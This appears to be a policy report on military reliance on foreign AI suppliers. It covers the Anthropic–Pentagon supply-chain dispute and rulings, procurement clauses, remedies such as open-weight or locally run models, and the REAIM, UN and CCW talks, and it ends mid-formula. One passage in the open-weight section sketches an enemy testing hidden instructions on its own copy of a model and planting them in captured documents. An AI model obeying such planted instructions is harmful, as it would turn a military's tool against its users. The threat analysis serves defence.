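Each problem needs its own remedy. A second supplier helps during an outage but offers little protection against a government that can give orders to both suppliers. A guarantee of continuous service does not help testers find out how often the system is wrong.

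### The British debate over a "kill switch"

Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, called for more national control over AI in an April speech at RUSI, a London defence think tank, according to The European's *Britain must shape AI future*. The government's release on the speech, reprinted in Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026), promised more support for British technology firms and a plan for AI hardware. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski use the phrase "foreign kill switch" in a white paper that the University of Surrey announced. They think Britain has almost no chance of matching American and Chinese investment, and advise it to run advanced models on its own premises instead of trying to build them.

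"Kill switch" can mean a hidden means of turning equipment off from a distance, or the ordinary power to suspend accounts, refuse licences and stop updates. In March 2025 European politicians asked whether Washington could disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to their countries, and the American office that runs the programme denied that any kill switch existed. The denial may well be true, but the jets still need American spare parts and regular updates to the data they use to recognise threats. Public evidence supports only the existence of the ordinary power, but that power would be enough to ground a fleet or cut off access to software.

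Anthropic reportedly withheld a model from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), though this appears to be unconfirmed. AISI did run Anthropic's Mythos 5 in its July tests, without the filters against misuse, so the company had not shut the institute out altogether. If Anthropic did withhold another model, it would matter whether the company chose to or Washington asked it to. In either case, AISI could not have insisted on access, because it tests models by agreement with their developers.

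The best-documented case of a military fearing a kill switch is American, and the company it suspected was American too.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

#### The uses the company refused

The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

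Only the contract enforced these limits. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or block a forbidden use.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two prohibitions, which concerned lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

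Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. He called the company's concerns understandable but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to comply. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that today's technology cannot safely support some uses.

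#### The designation

On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred the military's contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. A formal letter followed on 4 March. That morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing that "we are very close here".

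Michael had set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo two days earlier, arguing that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The evidence in court contradicted this. Anthropic hands over a finished model that does not change by itself, and the company cannot access, alter or shut it down afterwards. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before they use it. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into models already in use, and conceded that Claude is no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

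Michael's complaint about approvals was more practical. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. If so, the arrangement was bad, because an officer facing an attack cannot wait for a company to respond. But the Pentagon would have been asking for permission to go beyond the contract, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other part in operational decisions.

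#### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March. Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued. Lin (2026) stated in that order that the Pentagon did not have to use Anthropic's products and could move to other suppliers. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to suspend the designation made under the other law, citing the "active military conflict" with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The final rulings also differed.

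| | California district court | D.C. appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
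| Result | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September |

Both courts could be right about intent, because the laws are worded differently. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explains that the appeals judges did not dispute Lin's reading of the other law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought FASCSA required malice too.

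The appeals court and Lin cannot both be right about the motive. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the appeals court, since he tied the designation to one contract term before the final public exchange. The scale of the response supports Lin. If the Pentagon feared only that Claude might fail in military systems, it had no need to stop a caterer with a military contract from using Claude for the caterer's own accounts. Michael's memo also listed the company's "increasingly hostile" dealings with the press among his reasons.

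Some of the evidence that persuaded the appeals court looks weak compared with Lin's account of the same events. The majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. The majority also accepted that the company had objected to a military operation. Lin described this as a question from one unnamed executive, and found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection.

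According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court's majority concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company can't access the model afterwards. By that reasoning, any developer that trains a model to refuse some requests could pose a supply-chain risk.

#### Where the case stands

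Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026) expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court did not appear to have decided by early December.

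In the meantime, the FASCSA designation applies. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat it as an active requirement, but according to Mondaq, they need not remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His account does not match the court record, which shows that the parties were by then arguing about only two uses.

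#### The terms other companies accepted

On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. In February he told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models are on GenAI.mil, presumably accepted the clause, though Google and xAI do not appear to have published their terms.

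OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, and it published some of the wording. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Within days OpenAI said it had added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety software and security-cleared staff involved.

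| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms, as it described them |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited for lethal autonomous warfare | Prohibited where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | Mass surveillance prohibited | Intentional domestic surveillance prohibited |
| If Pentagon policy changes | The limit stays | The limit on weapons may change with it |
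| Means of enforcement | The contract only | The contract, safety software and staff |

OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's as written, because it relies on the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which bans none of them outright and which the Pentagon can rewrite. But OpenAI kept some technical means of noticing or blocking a forbidden use, while Anthropic would have had to trust the Pentagon to comply. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". Outsiders cannot judge whether he is right without knowing what the software blocks.

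### Who should decide what a military may do with a model

The government's case is based on accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, and courts can restrain him, but the head of an AI company is not elected. Commanders also need tools that work when needed. If a dozen suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, an officer would have to know which model each system used before giving an order. The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's concern that people could die if a model refused instructions during an operation.

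A supplier can reply that it knows best how its product fails, and that a use can be lawful without being proven to work. Sellers also routinely refuse customers. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer stopped distributors from selling its products for executions, which were lawful in many American states. Those states had to look for other drugs or methods, and none of them barred its contractors from dealing with Pfizer.

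The two positions partly overlap. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. Lin held that the Pentagon may buy from whomever it likes. The disagreement is over whether the government may also cut a company off from other customers because it refused. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), another law firm's analysis, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that would not send its staff into a war zone without protection would now be a supply-chain risk as well.

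The government has the better argument on the choice of supplier and on real-time approvals, but not on the wider ban, which protected no military system. The dispute over autonomous weapons might have had a technical solution. Amodei's objection was about reliability, so the contract could have lifted the limit once independent testers had measured an agreed error rate. Better accuracy would not settle the surveillance dispute, which is about how closely a government should watch its own citizens, but Congress could settle it for every supplier at once.

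In one week, the US government threatened both to force an AI company to serve the military and to bar it from doing so. An ally that used the company's models had no say in either threat, and its own contract could not have prevented them.

### What a procurement contract can secure

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Goussac and Boulanin (2026) for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, argues that states can turn broad promises about military AI into duties when they buy the systems. A ministry has to write testable requirements before it invites bids. The contract then determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who answers for a failure.

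One recommendation is that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documents and test procedures. A requirement such as "The system must be reliable" is too vague for a supplier to build to. If the requirement sets an error rate and the conditions in which it applies, as in the example of the imagined reconnaissance drone, the supplier knows what to build and the buyer has grounds to reject a product that fails.

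Armed forces want to buy AI faster, and ministries may see procurement requirements as a delay. Goussac and Boulanin answer that buying in short rounds gives officials more chances to ask whether a system is needed and whether it works. This holds only if someone is able to reject the system. They concede that ministries lack technical staff, that suppliers guard their secrets, and that it is hard to establish how states apply their principles when they buy. Their argument is therefore about procurement's potential, with little evidence yet of its effects. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) finds similar gaps in Britain and recommends new forms of contract, more expertise inside the ministry and a market of trusted firms to check AI systems.

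Argüello (2026) wrote *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* for the NPSGLOBAL Foundation, which she founded and chairs. The paper proposes five questions that a state should be able to answer before it signs an agreement. A contract can provide part of the answer to each.

| Question, in short | What the contract can require | What it cannot secure |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls updates and remote access? | Notice of every change, and a right to keep the old version | Security fixes for a version the supplier has abandoned |
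| Which countries' laws bind the provider? | A warning of any order that affects the service, and a copy of the software held by a third party | Protection from the supplier's own government |
| Can the state audit, test and explain the system? | Logs, test results and access for the state's own testers | An explanation of every output |
| What happens after an incident? | A deadline for reports, a named investigator and a right to suspend use | Reports of incidents that the supplier hasn't noticed |
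| Can the state leave without losing capacity? | Its data in a usable format, and a handover period | Staff who can still do the work |

A clause that requires 30 days' notice of an update may not leave enough time for retesting, since 3,000 trials could take two months. The right to keep using the old version in the meantime is more useful than the notice.

The deadline for reporting an incident should run from when the supplier first has reason to suspect one. A 72-hour deadline would have brought OpenAI's warning about the Medicare break-in almost four weeks earlier, though it would not have shortened the weeks before anyone at OpenAI noticed.

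Contracts also need clauses covering how they end. Argüello lists deleting data, revoking passwords, retiring hardware and making sure that nobody else can reuse the model or its settings. Without such clauses, a ministry could stop paying and lose the service while the supplier kept a model tuned on the ministry's images, and with it information about what the ministry's sensors can see.

No contract clause can fully protect a buyer against foreign law. The United States can normally cancel or suspend its government-to-government arms sales when its national interest requires. A private supplier that obeys an order from its own government will usually have a legal excuse for breaking its contract. Even if the buyer won damages, they would come years too late to restore a targeting system during a battle.

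A state's bargaining power limits the contract terms it can get. The Pentagon can demand "any lawful use" because it is a huge customer, whereas a small state may have to accept the supplier's standard terms. Argüello proposes that states share model clauses and checklists, and learn to judge and supervise these systems before acquiring the most sensitive ones. If several small states refused to buy unless their testers had access, a supplier would have more reason to grant it.

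### What the remedies cost, and the risks they add

#### Sovereign models

Foreign suppliers have the least power over a state that builds and runs its own model, but this is also the most expensive remedy. Researchers at Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion each by 2027. A leading model also falls behind within a year or so. Britain's Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million in total, according to *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, an article from the British technology trade body techUK.

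Narrow systems cost far less to build. A detector that finds vehicles in drone video depends more on good images than on a very large budget, and a small Ukrainian firm already trains software that steers drones to their targets. A state could therefore build its own detectors and rent a language model for summaries, since losing that service for a week would be inconvenient but would not cause a defeat.

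Replacing a foreign model with a less accurate national one would reduce the risk of a cut-off but cause more errors every day. A ministry that owns its model also has no supplier who might refuse a use. Supporters of Hegseth's position would welcome that, while supporters of Amodei's would see it as the loss of a check on how the ministry uses AI. The country would still depend on foreign technology, because the chips for training and running large models are mostly American designs.

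TechUK argues that the location of a system matters less than whether the buyer can independently verify what it does. This is partly right, because a British-built model that nobody had tested in the field would be unsafe despite being sovereign. But testing alone would not help a force that lost access to a well-tested foreign model.

#### Foreign models on local servers

The Surrey proposal avoids the cost of training. Britain would run an American model on British machines, so the supplier could neither switch it off nor change it suddenly. The Pentagon's version of Claude shows that this can work, since Anthropic could not access the models it had handed over. But this did not prevent the rupture between them, and the Pentagon gave up a model that still worked. An ally that lost its licence would likewise keep a working copy, but the copy would be illegal to use or would slowly go out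 of date.

Developers may also hesitate to give foreign governments copies of their most valuable product, which a thief could then steal from more places.

#### Several suppliers

If one supplier's service is down for 0.5% of the year, its users lose about 44 hours. Two suppliers whose outages are unrelated are down at the same time for 0.005 × 0.005 of the year, or about 13 minutes. But suppliers often share a cloud provider. If a common fault stops both for 0.1% of the year, the loss rises to about nine hours. If both suppliers are American, a US government order could stop them for months.

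Keeping a second supplier's model in reserve also doubles the testing. Suppose each supplier issues four updates a year, and each update needs 3,000 trials. The two suppliers' updates would then need 24,000 trials a year, which would take a test centre running 50 a day 480 days. A force that skips the tests on its reserve model will discover the faults only when it has to use it.

Even the richest buyer needs time to switch suppliers. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, yet Trump allowed up to six months for the change, and techUK says the US military had no adequate substitute for Claude. A second supplier is useful only if staff already work with it regularly. Allies that share one model would also share its faults, which is a reason to choose backup models from different developers.

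#### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model itself, so anyone can download and run it. Nobody can withdraw a copy that a ministry already has, and testers can examine it as closely as they like. The download is usually free, but the ministry has to pay for servers and for engineers to adapt and maintain the model. Licences sometimes restrict military use.

An enemy can download the same open-weight model that a military uses. It could try thousands of hidden instructions on its own copy until one worked, then plant that instruction in documents it expected the military to capture. A military that has the weights also can't be sure of finding every backdoor. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and a NATO member would be reluctant to trust those models with intelligence reports. Chinese researchers with military links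 have built on Llama, a model from the American company Meta.

Open-weight models are therefore better as a reserve than as the main tool for sensitive work. If its staff had tested them beforehand, a headquarters could use them to keep translating and summarising during a cut-off, though perhaps less well.

A force can learn how dependent it is on its main AI system, without buying anything, by disconnecting the system unannounced for a day partway through an exercise and counting the tasks that stop. If officers can no longer draw up a target list by hand, or nobody knows where the old maps are, the force has found a dependence that a contract clause or a second supplier would not have revealed.

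## International commitments on military AI

A procurement contract can set a maximum error rate or a deadline for reporting incidents, but it binds only its buyer and supplier. Since 2023 governments have also tried to agree on safeguards for many armed forces at once, through a US-led declaration, the REAIM summits, the UN General Assembly and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Of these, only the CCW is a treaty, and its members have not yet used it to make rules for AI.

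### The US-led declaration of 2023

The US State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, during the first REAIM summit, and revised it that November. States that endorse it agree that their armed forces should:

- adopt principles for responsible military AI
- take steps, such as legal reviews, to stay within international law
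- have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, including weapons
- reduce unintended bias
- take appropriate care when developing and using AI
- use data and methods that their own defence staff can audit
- train users to know a system's limits and resist automation bias
- give each system an explicit, well-defined use
- test it for that use throughout its life, and check that self-learning systems keep their critical safety features
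- be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off

The measure on self-learning systems would apply to models like those the AUKUS partners retrained in flight. But each government judges for itself what is "appropriate", and no outside body collects reports or hears complaints. In its revision, the State Department removed the first version's promise of human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

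Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. Officials from the endorsing states met near Washington in March 2024 and formed three working groups, on assurance, accountability and oversight.

The declaration is probably dormant. The Trump administration does not appear to have renounced it or reconvened the endorsing states. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn describe the declaration's training and advice for other states as work "previously done", and suggest that REAIM take over some of it. Horowitz was a Pentagon official when the United States launched the declaration.

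### The three REAIM texts

The REAIM summits began as a Dutch initiative, and middle powers have led them since.

| | Call to Action (The Hague, 2023) | Blueprint for Action (Seoul, 2024) | Pathways to Action (A Coruña, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main content | General concerns, and an invitation to write national strategies | Principles, such as human responsibility | Procedures for putting the principles into practice |
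| Endorsing states | More than 50 | More than 60 | 35 at the summit, 45 by July |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Human control over nuclear weapons | No clause | Included | No clause |

The third text is the most specific of the three and drew the least support. Yasmin Afina, the UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Delegates also blamed tension between the United States and Europe.

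#### The 2026 clauses

REAIM's 2026 text is an invitation to states, companies and researchers. Its authors left the most important choices to each government.

| Subject and clause | What the text recommends | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (14) | Consider assessing legal, humanitarian and operational risks before deployment, and update the assessments | Whether to do one, and how much risk is too much |
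| Testing (15) | Promote robust testing, include it in doctrine and purchasing, and link each system to the uses it passed tests for | Error rates, number of trials, and who does the testing |
| Audit trails (18) | Keep records throughout a system's life | What to record, and who may read it |
| Incident reporting (18) | Have a mechanism for reports and lessons learned | What counts as an incident, who receives the report, and by when |
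| Accountability (10, 19, 20) | Keep people answerable for actions and omissions, with clear chains of command | Who investigates, and whether they publish |
| Confidence-building (23) | Voluntarily share policies and review methods, hold joint exercises, explore visits and consider crisis communications | Whether to do any of it |

The testing clause is the most useful because an army that followed it could not approve a language model for general use and then let staff use it for targeting. The word "promote" weakens the clause, since a ministry can promote testing and still field an untested drone.

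The clause on incident reporting is much weaker. Both Britain and Kenya have endorsed the text, but if a British military AI agent accidentally entered a Kenyan hospital network, Britain could write an internal report, tell Kenya nothing and still have followed the clause. The confidence-building clause covers sharing policies and lessons but does not mention notifying another state of an accident.

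Accountability under the text covers omissions as well as actions. An officer who failed to correct a ten-year-old database entry could therefore be responsible for what followed, even if someone else ordered the strike. The text also suggests digital forensics and after-action reviews, but only as measures that states might "consider". The Pentagon investigated the strike at Minab but still has not published any official findings. The United States did not endorse the text, and this clause would not have required it to publish them.

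#### What the Global Commission wanted

The Dutch government set up the Global Commission on REAIM in 2023 to advise states. Its September 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, made five core recommendations. According to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, the states at A Coruña took up two of them. These were to base military AI on ethical principles and international law, and to adopt national policies that keep people responsible throughout a system's life.

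They left out three:

- a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons
- a permanent mechanism for dialogue
- a central network of experts to spread knowledge

RSIS attributes the first omission to nuclear-armed states' reluctance to accept conditions on their arsenals, and the other two to the cost of new institutions. The explanation for the nuclear clause is incomplete, because the United States, Britain and France had all endorsed a non-binding version in the Seoul text. The states at A Coruña could have repeated it without giving anything up.

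The omission of the expert network matters less, because the text recommends regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contact points, which could do much of the same work if funded.

#### Who endorsed the 2026 text

Of the 85 states at the summit, 35 endorsed the text on the day. Three weeks later RSIS counted 40 endorsements, and by early July the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45. The list includes Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Ukraine, Pakistan and Türkiye, but not Russia, India or Israel.

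Eight of NATO's 32 members also did not sign it: the United States, Poland, the three Baltic states, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Poland and the Baltic states had endorsed the American declaration, which has similar provisions, so they probably didn't object to the content. They may have been unwilling to sign something that the United States had declined to sign.

Kenya will host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. In February, RSIS had asked whether there would be one.

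### The General Assembly resolutions

The Netherlands and South Korea also took military AI to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. The Assembly's resolutions can require the UN to produce a report or hold a meeting, but they are only recommendations to member states and do not bind their armed forces.

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 in December 2024, with only Russia and North Korea voting against. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout a system's life, and asked the Secretary-General to gather states' views, especially on uses other than autonomous weapons. Those uses include decision-support systems like Maven, which the talks on autonomous weapons largely do not cover.

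A year later the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. According to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the United States joined Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in voting against. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. The resolution provided only for informal talks in Geneva on the Secretary-General's report, proposals for new norms and possible next steps. RSIS lists the talks for three days in June 2026. Informal talks cannot adopt rules, so the United States was voting only against holding a discussion.

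American officials repeated this view in October 2026, when the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, debated the subject again. PressAfrik reports that they argued the UN was the wrong place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain". The European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control. The Assembly usually votes on the committee's texts in December. At the start of the month, the Netherlands and South Korea did not appear to have announced a successor to 80/58.

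### The talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 parties. They began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, and in 2023 they asked a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025), without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years. It finished overnight on 4–5 September 2026, after its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stopped the clock, a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline.

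#### What the experts agreed

Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026) reports that the group did not publish the text straight away, so the first accounts came from people who took part in the talks or followed them. In den Bosch summarised the text a week later, in a meeting transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The experts had defined an autonomous weapon, confirmed that humanitarian law applies to it, and agreed that complying with that law requires control and human judgement. They also listed ways to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

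The definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems was an achievement, because states had argued about it for a decade. The group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. On the closing day, according to another UN transcript, In den Bosch explained that the final version depends on what a system can do. The experts had rejected wording based on its purpose or main function. A weapon still counts if people give it a class of targets and it decides which objects belong to that class, but the case is different if people have picked out a particular formation themselves.

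The Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia would meet this definition, since their operators had loaded software to look for certain objects. A Ukrainian drone that can find its own targets apparently would too, even on a flight where the pilot chooses the target. Under this definition, a government could not exempt a weapon by promising to use it only in its more restricted mode.

The experts agreed on less about how such weapons must perform. Russia and the United States insisted on changes late in the talks, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The group removed references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law, which applies only in armed conflict, so peacetime police use of the same weapons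 would not be covered. In den Bosch says the risk measures still require that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects, which partly preserves the idea of predictability.

The group also failed to settle when a modified weapon needs a new legal review, which France and the United States both identified as unfinished work. Retraining a system in the field raises this question, and no existing treaty resolves it.

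Türkiye joined the consensus with reservations that show how much the wording left unsettled. Its delegate said "must" in the text only restated states' existing obligations, and that control did not mean constant human control of a weapon in every phase of its use. She added that the text should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

#### What the different sides wanted

Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. Its delegate argued that existing law fully covers these weapons, that they can reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. He also argued that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion.

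The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. But it proposed more work than Russia did, including a multi-year mandate, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law to autonomous weapons.

By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Campaigners wanted the negotiations to last a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The Red Cross also wanted a binding instrument, with the bans it has long sought on unpredictable and anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Its case became harder to make in Geneva after the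 experts deleted the word "predictability". China did not take a clear side and called for a mandate that everybody could accept.

#### The two-year mandate

At the review conference of 16–20 November, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The conference president told reporters that the parties had agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) gives the word as "elaborate". The experts have until 2028 and will recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol (Anews).

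Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, a legal advocacy group, called this "pushing the can down the road". That is a little harsh, because the old mandate was to write elements of an instrument and the new one is to write the instrument itself. But the new text will also need consensus, as will any decision to make it binding. Russia and the United States have each said they do not want a binding instrument, and either can block one.

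Treaty supporters can get around a veto by negotiating a treaty outside the CCW, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Most states joined those treaties, but not the United States, Russia or China. In October 2026, 163 states backed a First Committee resolution calling for negotiations, so there would be enough support to start. South Africa and South Korea both warned against splitting the work between forums. South Africa's warning carries more weight with campaigners because South Africa supports binding rules.

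Panama mentioned the other option, Article 8 of the CCW, which allows a majority of parties to call a conference on a new protocol. Seventy of the 128 parties is a majority. The conference would probably work by consensus too, so opponents would keep their veto but have to refuse in public.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", because they want responsible limits but fear limiting themselves when their adversaries do not. Game theorists show the problem with a table like this one, where the numbers rank one state's results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

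| | Rival limits itself | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| State limits itself | 3 | 1 |
| State does not | 4 | 2 |

The state gets a better result by refusing limits, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both refuse, and each gets a payoff of 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both accepted limits.

Whether a safeguard fits this pattern depends on its costs. Suppose a state that adopts it gains a benefit *b* at a cost *c*, and gains a further *e* if its rival adopts it too.

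- If *b* > *c*, the state should adopt the safeguard whatever its rival does.
- If *b* < *c* < *b* + *e*, each state wants the other to adopt it but has no reason to go first. This is the prisoner's dilemma.
- If *c* > *b* + *e*, an agreement would leave both sides worse off.

#### Safeguards that pay for themselves

Testing usually falls into the first group, up to a point. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones a month and 60% hit their targets. A software update should raise this to 70%, but one update in ten has a hidden fault that cuts it to 30%, and the army takes a month to notice. A week of testing delays the good updates, which loses about 22 hits on average (a quarter of the 100 extra hits a month, nine times out of ten). It also avoids an average loss of 30 hits (300 in the month before the army notices the fault, one time in ten). So the army should test even if its enemy never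 does. Two months of testing would lose 180 hits, so by this estimate it would not be worth it.

When its weapons miss tanks or kill allies, an army itself suffers, as the Americans and British did with the Patriot missile system in 2003, but foreign civilians suffer when a faulty drone hits the wrong target. Self-interest therefore leads an army to test its weapons less than it should, even without a rival. Legal duties are meant to correct this, and a rival's bad behaviour does not excuse an army from them.

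| Safeguard | Its value if rivals do nothing |
|---|---|
| Quick tests, and training for users | High, because they prevent wasted weapons and friendly fire |
| Audit trails | High, because they help an army find its own faults |
| Protecting data from tampering | High, and higher still if rivals try to corrupt it |
| Telling a rival about an accident | Useful if it prevents retaliation, though embarrassing |
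| Publishing policies and review methods | Modest, at little cost |
| Checks that mainly protect foreign civilians | Real, but the army gains only part of the benefit |
| A crisis channel | None unless the rival answers |
| Giving up drones that search for their own targets | Possibly negative on a jammed battlefield |

The American delegation made a similar point in Geneva when it called voluntary exchanges between states a transparency measure that would be "beneficial on its own". A crisis channel is not a prisoner's dilemma either, because once both sides are answering calls, neither gains by stopping.

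#### How well the explanation fits

Fear of rivals does not seem to be the main obstacle to agreement. If it were, states would resist limits on their weapons but readily endorse measures that benefit them whatever their rivals do. The 2026 REAIM text consists almost entirely of such measures, all optional, yet most of the states at the summit did not endorse it on the day. The United States had accepted similar measures in 2023 and 2024, when Russia and China were also developing military AI. The bigger change since then has been in the American government.

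Fear of rivals does not easily explain the nuclear votes either. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, without waiting for Russia or China. In 2025 all three voted against resolution 80/23, which called for human control over nuclear command systems. The resolution was broader than their promise, but the votes suggest that some governments resist letting others set the terms, even for something they largely do already.

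Another explanation is the negotiating procedure. In *Lowest Common Denominator*, Geith (2026) used a new dataset and text analysis to study the CCW talks, and found that several great powers consistently opposed new rules while weaker states formed coalitions to gain influence. Together, these behaviours prevented the gradual exchange of concessions that consensus normally encourages. If Geith is right, majority voting would produce a stronger text without any change in states' fears, though the great powers might not join it.

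The prisoner's dilemma does fit limits on weapons. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined. Finland thought the ban would weaken it in a war. That same winter, it endorsed the 2026 REAIM text, a list of good practices that would not have this effect.

States can escape a prisoner's dilemma if they face each other year after year, because each can answer cheating by withdrawing its own restraint. With the numbers in the first table, restraint is worthwhile for a state that values next year's result at least half as much as this year's, provided it would be caught within a year. If cheating stays hidden for *k* years, the required weight is:

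2^(−1/*k*)

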